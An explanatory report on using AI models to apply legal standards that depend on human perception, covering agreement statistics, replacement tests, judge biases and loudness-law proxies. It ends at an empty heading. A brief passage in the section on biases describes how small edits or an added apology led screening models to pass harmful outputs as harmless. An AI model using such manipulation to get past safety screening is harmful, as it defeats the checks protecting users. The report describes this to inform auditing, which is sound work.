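# AI Models as Judges of Human-Perception Standards in Law and Audits

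## Legal standards that depend on what people perceive

Whether some legal rules apply depends on how people perceive something. For example, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires a company that offers a chatbot to design it so that users learn they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is already obvious to a person who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. This requirement took effect on 2 August 2026. Server logs can prove that software wrote every reply, but not that this was obvious, because obviousness depends on the reader as well as the reply. It therefore can't be measured without reference to people.

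The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) advise companies to work out who is likely to meet the system, including people outside its target market, and then to consider how informed and observant an average member of that audience is. The Commission wants the exception read strictly, so that it covers only cases where there is "almost no doubt left". A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies. A helpdesk chatbot whose replies customers may take for a person's does not, and neither does a robot pet that closely resembles the animal. The Commission also rejects the argument that everybody knows chatbots exist, because people who know this may still fail to recognise one.

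The obviousness test is a perception criterion, meaning a legal or policy standard whose application depends on how people perceive, understand or react to something. Such criteria are common. The EU definition of a deep fake depends partly on whether content would falsely appear authentic to a person, and American copyright cases can depend on whether an ordinary observer would find two works alike. Applying these criteria by asking people is slow and expensive. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) cites an estimate of $65,000 for each survey the US federal government runs, and an agency that wants to question ten or more people must first hold a 60-day public comment period and get approval from the White House budget office. This is why there is interest in model judges, this report's term for AI models that apply a perception criterion in place of human raters. A model judge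 may be a classifier trained on labelled examples, or a general language or vision model given the criterion as a written instruction.

### Whose perception counts

Every perception criterion has a reference audience, the real or hypothetical people whose perception determines whether the criterion is met. Four kinds of audience are common, and each calls for different evidence.

Sometimes the audience is a real population that a researcher could survey. American trademark law takes this approach to generic names, which can't be registered for the goods they name, as "wine" can't be for wine. The US Patent and Trademark Office wanted to treat any generic word followed by ".com" as generic too. In *United States Patent and Trademark Office v. Booking.com B. V.* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule because a name is generic only if consumers understand it as the name of a class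 of goods or services. If they understood "Booking.com" that way, Justice Ginsburg wrote, they might call the rival site Travelocity "a Booking.com". The company had submitted survey evidence that 74 percent of consumers recognised the name as a brand, according to SCOTUSblog's *Court holds that “generic.com” marks may be registered trademarks or service marks*. Justice Sotomayor warned in her concurrence that surveys can have flaws and that dictionaries and ordinary usage also count as evidence. All of these sources are evidence of the same fact, which is what consumers think the word means.

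Other rules refer to a hypothetical person, such as the reasonable person of negligence law, the ordinary observer or the average consumer. The American obscenity test refers to both a real population and a hypothetical person, and the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished the two in *Pope v. Illinois* (1987). Jurors apply the standards of their community when they decide whether a work appeals to prurient interest and whether it is patently offensive. They must also decide whether the work lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. In *Pope*, the trial judges had told two juries to judge magazines by how ordinary adults across Illinois would view them. The Supreme Court held that this was wrong for the question of value, which depends on whether a reasonable person would find such value in the work. It added in a footnote that a work can meet this standard even if only a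 minority of the population sees any value in it.

A third kind of audience is a vulnerable part of the public. The European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), which prohibits unfair commercial practices, normally uses the average consumer as its benchmark. When a trader aims a practice at children, the benchmark becomes the average child in that group. It also becomes the average member of the vulnerable group when a trader can foresee that a practice will distort the behaviour only of people who are susceptible because of age, infirmity or credulity. The US Federal Trade Commission has had a similar policy since 1983, and names children, the elderly and the terminally ill as examples. The European Commission goes further in the chatbot guidelines. Under them, a company whose system is open to the general public cannot rely on it being obvious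 that the system is a machine if the public includes vulnerable people to whom this is less obvious. A rating averaged over a thousand healthy adults does not measure how these groups perceive a practice or system, and adding more healthy adults to the sample does not change that.

Finally, some rules concern whether people's beliefs or behaviour actually change. The directive defines material distortion as impairing a consumer's ability to make an informed decision and thereby causing a purchase or other transactional decision that the consumer "would not have taken otherwise". This is a causal claim, so the natural evidence is an experiment in which some people see the message and comparable people do not. Asking raters how persuasive a message seems only predicts the result of such an experiment. A regulator can still act on a good prediction, because the directive also covers practices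 that are merely likely to distort behaviour.

### What a survey can settle

If the audience is a real population, a well-run survey can confirm or refute a claim about it, which gives a model judge a definite result to match. The standard is less clear when the person is hypothetical. The European Union's directive states that the average consumer test "is not a statistical test" and leaves national courts to use their own judgement about the typical reaction, though they may consider empirical research. But as Duivenvoorde notes in *Thematic Analysis*, a book chapter on the directive's consumer benchmarks, the behaviour that the EU's Court of Justice expects of the average consumer partly reflects how the Court would like consumers to behave. The chatbot rule has the same problem, since the Commission bases its well-informed and observant person on the average consumer.

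Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, use a spill on a grocery shop's floor to explain the two sides of reasonableness. One could ask how long shops usually take to mop up, or how long they should take. If every shop in town left spills for an hour, an hour would be average but might still be negligent. Legal scholars disagree about which of these defines the reasonable person, and Arbel groups their views as descriptive, prescriptive or a combination of the two. Lay people seem to combine them. Kevin Tobia asked more than two hundred participants about quantities such as the length of a building delay, and found that the amount they called reasonable tended to fall between what they thought was average and what they thought was ideal.

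So a poll is relevant to what a reasonable person would think but does not settle it. Arbel's proposal respects this limit. Judges would consult simulated lay opinion roughly as they consult a dictionary, and would have to explain any departure from it. Even this modest role could matter a good deal, because courts rarely have better evidence. Tushnet (2026) observes in *IPSC Breakout Session 3 Trademark Confusion & Consumer Perception*, notes on an August 2026 conference, that many areas of American law depend on how an audience understands a message, but that courts use surveys only under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark and false advertising statute. In labour law, for example, tribunals decide how employees perceive an employer's speech without asking any workers. A model judge in those areas would only have to be more accurate than a judge's guess to be an improvement, but the normative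 half of the question would remain open.

### Three uses of a model judge

How good a model judge has to be depends on how its output is used. The least demanding use is screening, where the model checks a large set of items and passes the suspicious ones to people, who decide. A false alarm takes up some of a reviewer's time, but a miss is worse because no person ever looks at the item.

A model judge can also estimate a rate, such as the share of posts on a platform that break a rule. Individual errors matter less for this purpose if they roughly cancel out, or if somebody measures them on a hand-checked sample and corrects for them. For example, in Thomas Reichert's study of trademark opinions, which Tushnet summarises, a language model read about 11,000 opinions from 1970 to 2025 and recorded which factors each court considered and how strongly each factor counted. A hand check of 1,002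 of these codings found 97% agreement on the weight of a factor and 100% on its direction. Reichert could then report that courts discuss 6.35 factors per case on average and that only 40% of them go through the full list. These accuracy figures apply to recording what courts wrote, and do not carry over to the harder task of judging whether consumers would be confused.

Deciding a single case is the most demanding use, because errors can't average out. Patel and colleagues put 25 questions about legally reasonable amounts to 26 language models and to 500 people, about half of whom gave the reasonable amount and half the ideal one. Overall, the models tracked the human answers fairly well. The tests detected no difference between models and people on the number of weeks a building project may overrun, or the number of inappropriate remarks a co-worker may make before someone should report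 them. But people gave a median of 10 days for how long the government may detain an immigrant before deportation, while the models gave a median of 90. For non-compete clauses, which stop former employees from joining a competitor, the medians were 6 and 12 months. A model that does well on average over the 25 questions could therefore still be far off in a case that depends on one of these two. Arbel repeated three published experiments with models in place of people and found a related weakness. The models were better at identifying which factors matter to lay people than at judging how much each one matters.

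### Reliability and validity

A judgment by a person or a model can lack reliability or validity. Reliability is how consistently different raters, or the same rater measuring repeatedly, give the same answer. Validity is whether the measurement captures what the rule is about. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from the social sciences and connects poor reliability with random error and poor validity with systematic error. Averaging over more raters reduces random error but not systematic error, and may make a wrong answer look more certain.

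Models can be extremely reliable in the sense that they repeat the same answer. When Patel and colleagues asked how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat for repairs, most of the models answered 24 nearly every time, while people's answers varied far more. The models share a tendency to give this answer, but it may not match what the law requires in a particular tenancy.

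Human raters can also agree on a wrong answer if they are answering a slightly different question from the one in the rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Judging facts, judging norms* with four invented codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for forum comments. For each code, they used 2,000 images or short texts. Twenty people per item, who had not seen the rule, said whether three features were present, such as high sugar content in a meal. Another twenty read the rule and said whether the item broke it. Each rule prohibited exactly those three features, so the researchers could turn the first group's answers into verdicts by counting any item with at least one feature as a violation.

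People who had only looked for features produced more verdicts of violation than people who had seen the rule. The difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. Telling the first group what setting the judgment was for did not eliminate the difference. Twenty raters might therefore all agree that a dog is large, while twenty others who had seen the rule would mostly let the dog stay. Models trained on the feature answers also found too many violations. This is a serious problem for any audit that reuses labels from an existing dataset, because the people who made the labels often never saw the rule that the audit is about.

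Wording can cause the same problem. Trademark law prohibits deceiving people about an affiliation between companies, and surveys ask about affiliation without explaining the word. Tushnet gives the example of a shopper who sees Poppi Lemon-Lime and thinks of Sprite. The shopper may truthfully report a connection between the two without being deceived about who makes the drink. Even if many respondents gave the same answer, their agreement would not show that they had been deceived.

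Correlation with human ratings, the usual argument for model judges, is good evidence only if the human ratings are valid, as Chehbouni and colleagues point out. Low agreement among people does not always mean that somebody made a mistake. In *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), a study of how people react to breaches of social norms, raters agreed only moderately, and the researchers took this as a real difference of opinion about the norms. When the reference audience is a real population, such disagreement is part of the finding, so a model judge that returned one confident answer would misdescribe that population even if it always sided with the majority.

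### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of reliability is the percentage of items on which two raters agree. It is misleading when most items are unremarkable. Suppose two raters each read the same 100 posts and each flag 10 as offensive, and that they agree on 5 of the flags:

| | Second rater flags | Second rater does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
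| First rater does not flag | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 5 + 85 = 90 posts, so raw agreement is 90%. Most of that comes from posts that neither would ever flag. If each rater had flagged 10 posts at random, both would have flagged a given post with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both would have passed it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the raters covered, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance:

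$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A model that never flagged anything would agree with the first rater on 90% of the posts, but its kappa would be 0. Kappa also depends on how common the flagged items are. If each rater had flagged 50 posts, 45 of them in common, raw agreement would again be 90%, but chance agreement would be only 50% and kappa would be 0.8. It is therefore risky to compare kappas between a dataset with many violations and one with few.

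Krippendorff's alpha is based on the same idea as kappa and has the same endpoints, but it is calculated from disagreement, as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it can give more weight to a disagreement between 1 and 5 on a scale than to one between 4 and 5. For the 100 posts, alpha is about 0.45, almost the same as kappa.

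Kappa and alpha treat the raters as equals. Auditors often instead treat one set of answers as correct, such as a panel's majority verdict, and measure how well a model reproduces it. Precision is the share of the model's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of the true violations that the model flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. If we take the first rater's flags as correct and the second rater is a model, the model's precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5.

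Suppose another model flags 30 of the posts and catches 9 of the 10 violations. Its precision is 0.3, its recall 0.9 and its F1 0.45, which is slightly worse than the F1 of the model that finds half the violations. But it is much better for screening, because reviewers read 30 posts instead of 100 and miss only one violation instead of five. The model with the higher F1 is better for estimating the rate of offensive posts. Its estimate is 10%, which is exactly right because its misses and false alarms happen to cancel, while the high-recall model's estimate is 30%. Neither model should decide what happens to a single post, because at least half of each model's flags are wrong.

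## How to test whether a model can replace human raters

Researchers usually defend a model judge by citing either the correlation between its scores and people's scores or the share of items on which its label matches the majority label of a human panel. Neither figure is enough to justify replacing the panel.

Correlation shows whether the model's scores rise and fall with people's, but it doesn't change if the model scores every item lower by the same amount. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical judge that scores answers about 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its scores could have a correlation of 0.95 with human scores but a kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of only 0.45. Legal rules tend to have a cut-off, and this judge would put many items on the wrong side of it.

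A model's rate of agreement with the majority label doesn't show how well a person would have done on the same task. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) found that GPT-4o matched the majority on 38% of items when sorting word associations into 16 types and on 68% when picking the better of two chatbot conversations, yet it was an acceptable substitute for a human rater for the word associations but not for the conversations. Two people agreed with each other only 33% of the time on the word associations, compared with 66% on the conversations.

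The useful comparison is therefore between the model and a human rater. A replacement test uses statistics to check whether the model agrees with a panel about as well as a human member does, or better.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon and colleagues propose the best-specified replacement test. It requires the model and at least three human raters to label the same random sample of items, usually 50 to 100.

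The researcher leaves out one rater, *j*. For each item, the model's score is the share of the remaining raters who chose the same label as the model, and the left-out rater is scored the same way. For numerical ratings, the score depends instead on the distance from the remaining raters' ratings. Whichever of the two has the higher score gets a point, and both get one if they tie. Averaging the points over all items gives two proportions, $\rho_j^f$ for the model and $\rho_j^h$ for the left-out rater.

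The model doesn't have to do better than the human. Because it is so much cheaper, it may do slightly worse, by a margin $\varepsilon$ that the researcher sets in advance. The model wins the comparison if the data reject the hypothesis that $\rho_j^f \le \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$. The test statistic is

$$t_j = \frac{\bar d_j - \varepsilon}{s_j/\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \bar d_j = \rho_j^h - \rho_j^f$$

where $n$ is the number of items and $s_j$ the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences in points. A strongly negative $t_j$ favours the model. The researcher repeats this for every rater, corrects for having run several tests, and computes the winning rate $\omega$, the share of raters against whom the model won. The model passes if $\omega$ is at least 0.5.

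Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara label 100 remarks as offensive or not. They all give the same label on 75 remarks, and the model's label matches theirs on 68 of those. On the other 25, one rater disagrees with the other two. That rater is Ana on 14 remarks, Ben on 9 and Cara on 2. The model's label matches the majority on all 25.

Now leave out Ana. On the 7 remarks where the model dissented from everybody, Ana matches Ben and Cara and the model does not, so Ana is ahead. On the 14 where Ana was alone, the model is ahead. The other 79 are ties, including the 11 on which Ben and Cara disagree, since any label then matches exactly one of them. So the model's proportion is (14 + 79)/100 = 0.93 and Ana's is (7 + 79)/100 = 0.86. With a margin of 0.1, the three comparisons come out as follows:

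| Rater left out | Rater ahead | Model ahead | Ties | $\rho^f$ | $\rho^h$ | $t$ | p-value | p-value needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 14 | 79 | 0.93 | 0.86 | −3.73 | 0.0002 | 0.0091 |
| Ben | 7 | 9 | 84 | 0.93 | 0.91 | −2.99 | 0.0018 | 0.0182 |
| Cara | 7 | 2 | 91 | 0.93 | 0.98 | −1.68 | 0.048 | 0.0273 |

The last column comes from the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false wins to 5%. It sorts the p-values and compares the *i*-th smallest of *m* with $\frac{i}{m} \times 0.05 / (1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{m})$. Cara's p-value of 0.048 would count as a win only without this correction. The model beats two of the three raters, so $\omega$ = 0.67 and it passes.

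The model passes only because of the margin, though. With a margin of 0.05 it would win against Ana alone and fail, and with no margin it would win against nobody. When Calderon and colleagues varied the margin for four models on ten real datasets, nearly every model failed below 0.05 and nearly every model passed above 0.3. They recommend a margin of 0.2 if the human raters are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers, because experts cost the most. This is sensible for a research budget, but in a legal dispute it would mean accepting a judge because it is cheap, even though it may agree with the panel less often than a person would, and the party that loses as a result may not be the one that saved the money.

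With these margins, and after trying several ways of prompting, the researchers found at least one model that passed on nine of the ten datasets. The models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably pass more often. But results differed within a single task. On photographs of skin lesions, every model tested passed on colour, but the models did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. An auditor therefore has to test each criterion separately.

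The test has weaknesses, most of which its inventors point out. If nearly all items deserve the same label, a model can pass by always giving that label, because most comparisons are then ties. This seems to have happened when experts rated summaries of news articles for factual consistency. The experts gave the top score 89% of the time, and the only model that passed was a small one from Mistral that also gave it very often. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels. Audits for legal violations will often need this correction, because violations are often rare.

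A model can also pass because the human raters are bad. A company could hire careless raters and show that its model is no worse than they are, so readers need to know who the raters were and how well they agreed with each other.

The test favours the majority, which is its most important limitation for perception criteria. The researchers prove that a model which always predicts the majority vote gets a perfect score. If one rater in three finds a remark offensive, perhaps because only that rater belongs to the group it insults, a model scores best by ignoring that rater. The researchers suggest giving such raters or labels more weight. When the reference audience is a vulnerable group, recruiting the whole panel from that group is simpler.

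### Two other replacement tests

An ordinary significance test is not suited to showing that a model and people are alike. If it finds no difference, the two may be the same, or the sample may have been too small to tell. For example, Patel and colleagues detected no difference between models and people on building delays, but that does not prove there is none. An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the difference exceeds some margin, and the researcher has to show that it is smaller than that margin in both directions.

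He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, apply this idea to Krippendorff's alpha. They compute alpha for a group of human raters, replace one rater at a time with a model, and test whether alpha stays within a margin of its original value. They base the margin on how much alpha differs between two groups of people who rated the same items.

The researchers tested GPT-4o mini on two datasets. The model passed on the first, in which 19 people rated films (p = 0.004), and alpha was 0.199 both before and after the replacements. It failed on the second, in which 43 people judged whether political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact were true (p = 0.155), even though alpha barely changed, from 0.098 to 0.100. The researchers attribute the failure to small margins and greater variability between raters.

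Both results are hard to interpret because the human raters agreed so little to begin with that replacing one of them could not lower agreement much. Replacing a PolitiFact rater with random labels only lowered alpha to 0.090, partly because one replacement has less effect in a larger group. The p-values also depend on how many times the researchers resampled the data. For the film ratings, they tended to fall as the number of resamples rose. Resampling adds no new ratings, so the film result is weaker evidence than p = 0.004 suggests.

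Han and colleagues use a third rule, in two steps. A model's scores must first have a correlation of at least 0.80 with the human average. The researchers then compute kappa for each pair of human raters and compare the model's average kappa with people, $\kappa_{model}$, with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the human pairs:

$$z = \frac{\kappa_{model} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

A model with *z* between −1 and 1 counts as human-like, and one above 1 as "super-consistent", meaning that it agrees with people more than they typically agree with each other. Of 54 models that checked answers against a reference answer, 36 had a high enough correlation to pass the first step. Of these, 23 were human-like and 4 were super-consistent. The other 9, a quarter of those that passed the first step, failed when the researchers measured actual agreement.

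With three raters, however, $\sigma$ is calculated from only three kappas, and the rule can give odd results. If the human pairs have kappas of 0.78, 0.80 and 0.82, $\sigma$ is about 0.016, and a model with a kappa of 0.78 fails with *z* = −1.2, although one human pair has the same kappa. If the human kappas are 0.65, 0.80 and 0.95, $\sigma$ is about 0.12, and a model with a kappa of 0.70 passes. The rule is stricter when the human kappas are closer together. For an audit, the Alternative Annotator Test is better because it compares the model with each person item by item and makes the tolerated shortfall explicit.

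### Two studies of legal writing

Two studies from 2026 checked model judges on legal texts. Both concern the quality of legal reasoning rather than a human-perception standard, but the raters' task was similarly open to disagreement.

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) studied the grading of German law exams, on which human graders disagree a lot. In an earlier study, 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' exams, and the highest and lowest grades for an exam were 6.47 points apart on average, on a scale from 0 to 18. For *BenGER*, the researchers took 15 new exam cases and selected three solutions to each, one by an unaided person, one by a person using AI and one by a language model. Three reviewers graded each of the 45 solutions blind, and the case's author also graded it. The main model judge, GPT-5.4-mini, used the same grading scheme.

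The model did well by the usual measures. Its grades had a correlation of 0.76 with the reviewers' average, and it was neither too strict nor too lenient overall. It was off by 10.8 points out of 100 on average, while the highest and lowest of the three human grades were typically 23.9 points apart. It also passed the Alternative Annotator Test on the human-written solutions, with a winning rate of 0.60 against the five reviewers. Claude Opus 4.7 passed too, but four other models did not.

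The researchers then used a variant of the test that compares how well the model and the other raters match a single trusted expert, in this case the person who wrote the case. GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate was again 0.60 on human-written solutions, but it was 0.00 on model-written ones. Nagl and colleagues call the 0.2 margin they used here stricter than the 0.15 for the blind reviewers, but a larger margin makes the test easier to pass, so the judge failed under the more lenient setting.

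Still, a winning rate of zero means only that the judge did not achieve a statistically significant win against any reviewer, not that it was worse than all of them. There were only 15 model-written solutions, and each reviewer had graded between 7 and 21 of the solutions being compared, far fewer than the recommended 50 to 100. Even a good judge will often fail with so little data. The pass is just as uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the main judge's winning rate runs from 0.15 to 0.95. The contrast is more believable because GPT-5.4-mini's correlation with the reviewers also fell, to 0.64, on model-written solutions, and all six judges had lower winning rates on them. Anyone auditing AI output should therefore validate the judge on AI output rather than assume that a pass on human writing carries over.

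In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 analyse freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights, using three prompts. Three senior law students rated 60 of these analyses, covering 22 cases, from 1 to 5 on how fully each carried out the steps of the Court's own reasoning. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro also rated the analyses.

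The models agreed with each other much more than the students did, with an alpha of 0.41 against 0.09. But the models' scores correlated only weakly with the students' average score, at 0.33 for GPT-5.5, 0.24 for DeepSeek and 0.16 for Claude. The researchers conclude that the model judges are reliable but not valid, because they share a pattern of judgment that differs from the human one.

This may be too harsh on the models. The students' scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time. The researchers explain that alpha was low because nearly all scores were near the top of the scale, which left little variation to agree about. The same lack of variation limits how well any judge can match the students' average. If we treat 0.09 as the reliability of one student, the Spearman–Brown formula puts the reliability of the average of three at 3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) ≈ 0.23. Even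 a judge that scored the true quality of every analysis perfectly would then have an expected correlation with that average of only about √0.23 ≈ 0.48. GPT-5.5's 0.33 is respectable by comparison, but Claude's 0.16 is not. The models also ranked the three prompts in the same order as the students did, so they were good enough to tell which prompt works best on average, but this study gives no reason to trust their score for a single analysis.

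*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) shows more clearly that a model can be reliable without being valid, though it covers only two small, older models. Nine people scored 300 short answers and agreed almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.97 between pairs of raters. One model gave the same score three times in a row for 97% of the answers and the other for 92%, but their correlations with the average human score were 0.28 and 0.34. The people agreed too closely for noise in their scores to explain these low correlations.

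### Biases of model judges

Many of the known errors of model judges are systematic, so averaging over many items does not remove them. In a survey of the evidence, Chehbouni and colleagues report that model judges tend to prefer an answer because it is long or because of its place in the list, and that they give higher scores to text from models of their own family. Some are swayed when told what the majority thinks. They also tend to mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance, and to apply their own idea of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt. This last problem is especially serious for a legal standard, because the legal definition of a term like "deceptive" may differ from the everyday one.

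Some of these biases have simple remedies. Han and colleagues reduced the effect of position by running every judgment twice, swapping the order of the two answers, and averaging the results. Using judges from several companies makes it easier to spot when a judge favors its own model family, but the judges' scores still aren't interchangeable. In the human rights study, DeepSeek scored the analyses' conciseness an average of 0.44 points higher than the students did, and Claude scored it 0.54 points lower, so a cut-off of 4 out of 5 would be stricter with Claude as the judge.

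Deliberate manipulation is harder to deal with. Chehbouni and colleagues cite experiments in which small changes to harmful outputs led screening models to classify up to 100% of them as harmless. In another experiment, adding an apology could be enough to fool the model. A replacement test on a random sample of ordinary items can't detect this weakness, because nobody wrote those items to fool the judge. Once a company knows which model will judge its advertisements or chatbots, it has a reason to tailor them to that model.

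Another common safeguard is to let the model decide easy cases and send hard ones to people. This only works if the cases the model finds hard can be identified, and these may differ from the cases people find hard. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, compared 17 small open-weight models with human raters on 1,600 summaries. They estimated each summary's quality from the ratings, adjusting for how strict or lenient each rater was, and then measured how far individual ratings differed from what this estimate predicted. Large differences indicated that a summary was hard to judge.

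The larger models' estimates of quality had a rank correlation of 0.69 with those of the expert raters, but the correlation between their measures of difficulty was only 0.09. Models had more trouble than people judging whether a summary was faithful to its source, and less trouble judging whether it was coherent. A reviewer who sees only the cases on which a panel of models disagrees would therefore miss many that people find contentious. The study does not show whether this is true of today's strongest models.

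### When more than one rating is defensible

The tests so far treat each human label as the rater's only answer. But a rater may think either answer is reasonable and pick one because the form requires it. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan and colleagues (2025) show that these forced choices can change which judge looks best and what researchers conclude from its ratings about the system under evaluation. They trace the effect to how raters may answer, how the researcher combines their answers, and which measure of agreement the researcher uses.

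An invented example shows how a ranking can flip. Of 100 remarks, 60 have one right answer. On the other 40, every rater thinks "offensive" and "not offensive" are both defensible, but picks "offensive" when forced to choose. Model X gets 54 of the 60 clear remarks right and calls all 40 borderline ones offensive. Model Y gets all 60 right and calls 20 of the borderline ones offensive.

| | Matches the forced choice | Gives a defensible answer |
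|---|---|---|
| Model X | 54 + 40 = 94 | 54 + 40 = 94 |
| Model Y | 60 + 20 = 80 | 60 + 40 = 100 |

A researcher who collected only forced choices would select model X, even though it makes six plain mistakes and model Y makes none. Researchers can avoid this by letting raters tick every answer they find defensible.

Which question to put to raters depends on the rule. If the standard is whether a reasonable person *could* take a remark as a threat, the relevant evidence is the set of defensible answers. If the standard is how most consumers *do* understand a name, the forced choice may match it better, because consumers in a shop also settle on one reading. In that case, model Y's answers on the borderline items are a poor guide to how the population would answer.

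### Correcting a model with a small human sample

A model that fails a replacement test can still be useful for estimating a rate or an average. This requires having people label a small random sample, measuring the model's error on it, and subtracting that error from the model's result on the full dataset. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a general version of this method, called prediction-powered inference, in 2023. Calderon and colleagues distinguish this method, which corrects an estimate that uses model labels, from their own test, which is meant to show that no human labels are needed beyond the test sample.

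Let $f(x)$ be the model's label for an item (1 for a violation and 0 otherwise) and $y$ the human label. The model labels a large set of *N* items $\tilde{x}_i$, and both the model and people label a separate random sample of *n* items $x_i$. The estimated rate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{x}_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i - f(x_i)\bigr)$$

The first term is the model's own estimate and the second is the correction. The standard error is approximately

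$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(y-f)}{n}}$$

Suppose a model flags 11% of 10,000 posts. In a separate sample of 500 posts, people flag 45, while the model flags 40 of those 45 and 10 that people did not flag. The model's rate in the sample is 1 percentage point too high (50 posts instead of 45), so the corrected estimate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.6 points. The 500 human labels alone would give 9% ± 2.5 points, and people would have to label nearly 1,200 posts to reach ±1.6 points without the model.

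The correction removes the model's bias however bad the model is, but a bad model doesn't save much work. With 30 false alarms in the sample instead of 10, the interval would be about ±2.4 points, hardly better than ignoring the model. Because it removes the bias, the method is much safer than replacement when the aim is an overall figure. The human sample must be random and come from the same population as the rest, so last year's labels won't do if the posts have changed. The method also can't correct decisions about single posts, since we can know that the model flags 1 point too many without knowing which flags are wrong.

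### If the human labels are wrong

Everything above uses human labels as the standard, but Chehbouni and colleagues argue that these labels often don't deserve that status. They cite a review of twenty years of studies in which people rated computer-written text. The review found that researchers often didn't define their criteria, and when they did, the definitions differed between studies.

This affects model judges tested on SummEval, the collection of rated news summaries on which the Mistral model passed and on which Cong and colleagues relied. SummEval's human raters compared five summaries at a time and scored the fluency of individual sentences from 1 to 5. Three later papers tested model judges against these scores. One gave the model a different definition of fluency and a scale from 1 to 3, another used the original definition with a scale from 1 to 100, and the third gave no definition.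 Correlating the model's scores with the human scores therefore compares answers to different questions.

Testing a model against crowd workers can also be circular. In *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, Hansen (2026) cites an estimate that 33 to 46% of crowd workers use language models to do their tasks. If so, a model whose ratings match the crowd's may partly be matching the output of other models.

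Hansen proposes validating labels without any human benchmark. The model labels a text, say as positive in tone, and a model then writes many new texts from that label. The label passes if the new texts resemble the original about as closely as they resemble one another. The model must also recover the right label from texts written for it, and texts written for different labels must be clearly different. Hansen acknowledges that a system that consistently swapped "positive" and "negative" in both labelling and writing would still pass every check, but she considers this very unlikely.

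A deeper problem for perception criteria is that the method assumes the text has a true label that a good enough reader could recover. That may be reasonable for the tone of a news article, but whether consumers would find an advertisement misleading is a fact about the consumers. A model could label and write "misleading" advertisements with perfect consistency and still be wrong about how the public would react to them.

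This also limits the objection. When the rule refers to a real population, the survey is meant to measure that population's reactions, and no better standard exists that could prove them wrong. But the raters may come from the wrong population, or answer a different question from the one in the rule. In the study by Balagopalan and colleagues, for example, raters who had not seen the rule found too many violations. These are faults in the survey, and an auditor can fix them by recruiting from the reference audience and showing raters the rule. This is affordable because replacement tests need only small samples, and careful answers on 100 items cost less than on 10,000.

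The objection is stronger when the standard is a hypothetical reasonable person, because a survey does not settle what such a person would think. In that case, passing a replacement test against a panel shows only that a model can replace the survey.

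## Loudness and readability formulas written into law

Lawmakers sometimes avoid the need for a survey by writing a formula into the law. American law has two long-standing examples, one for how loud television commercials sound and one for how easy insurance policies are to read. Each is a proxy adopted by law, a measurement that a legislature or regulator has openly chosen to stand in for human perception. Neither uses AI, but both settle a question about perception with a computed number, as a model judge would.

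### The CALM Act

Viewers have complained about loud commercials for almost as long as commercial television has existed. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US broadcasting regulator, noted in *Implementation of the Commercial Advertisement Loudness Mitigation (CALM) Act* (2012) that loud commercials had been a leading source of complaints since it began reporting its top complaints in 2002. Congress had already responded to the complaints by passing the *Commercial Advertisement Loudness Mitigation Act* (2010).

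Congress ordered the FCC to make the parts of an existing industry document, A/85, that deal with commercials mandatory for broadcasters and for cable and satellite companies. It did not ask the agency to set its own loudness limit. A/85 comes from the Advanced Television Systems Committee (ATSC), a non-profit standards organisation whose members include broadcasters, film companies and equipment makers. The FCC's rules took effect in December 2012.

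The rules require that a commercial's average loudness not exceed that of the surrounding programme, but they set no absolute limit. According to the National Association of Broadcasters guide *Commercial Advertisement Loudness Mitigation (CALM) Act*, A/85 recommends measuring a commercial's full soundtrack over its whole length, but measuring a programme by its "anchor element", usually the dialogue. A commercial can therefore comply and still be much louder than a whispered scene it interrupts.

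### How the algorithm measures loudness

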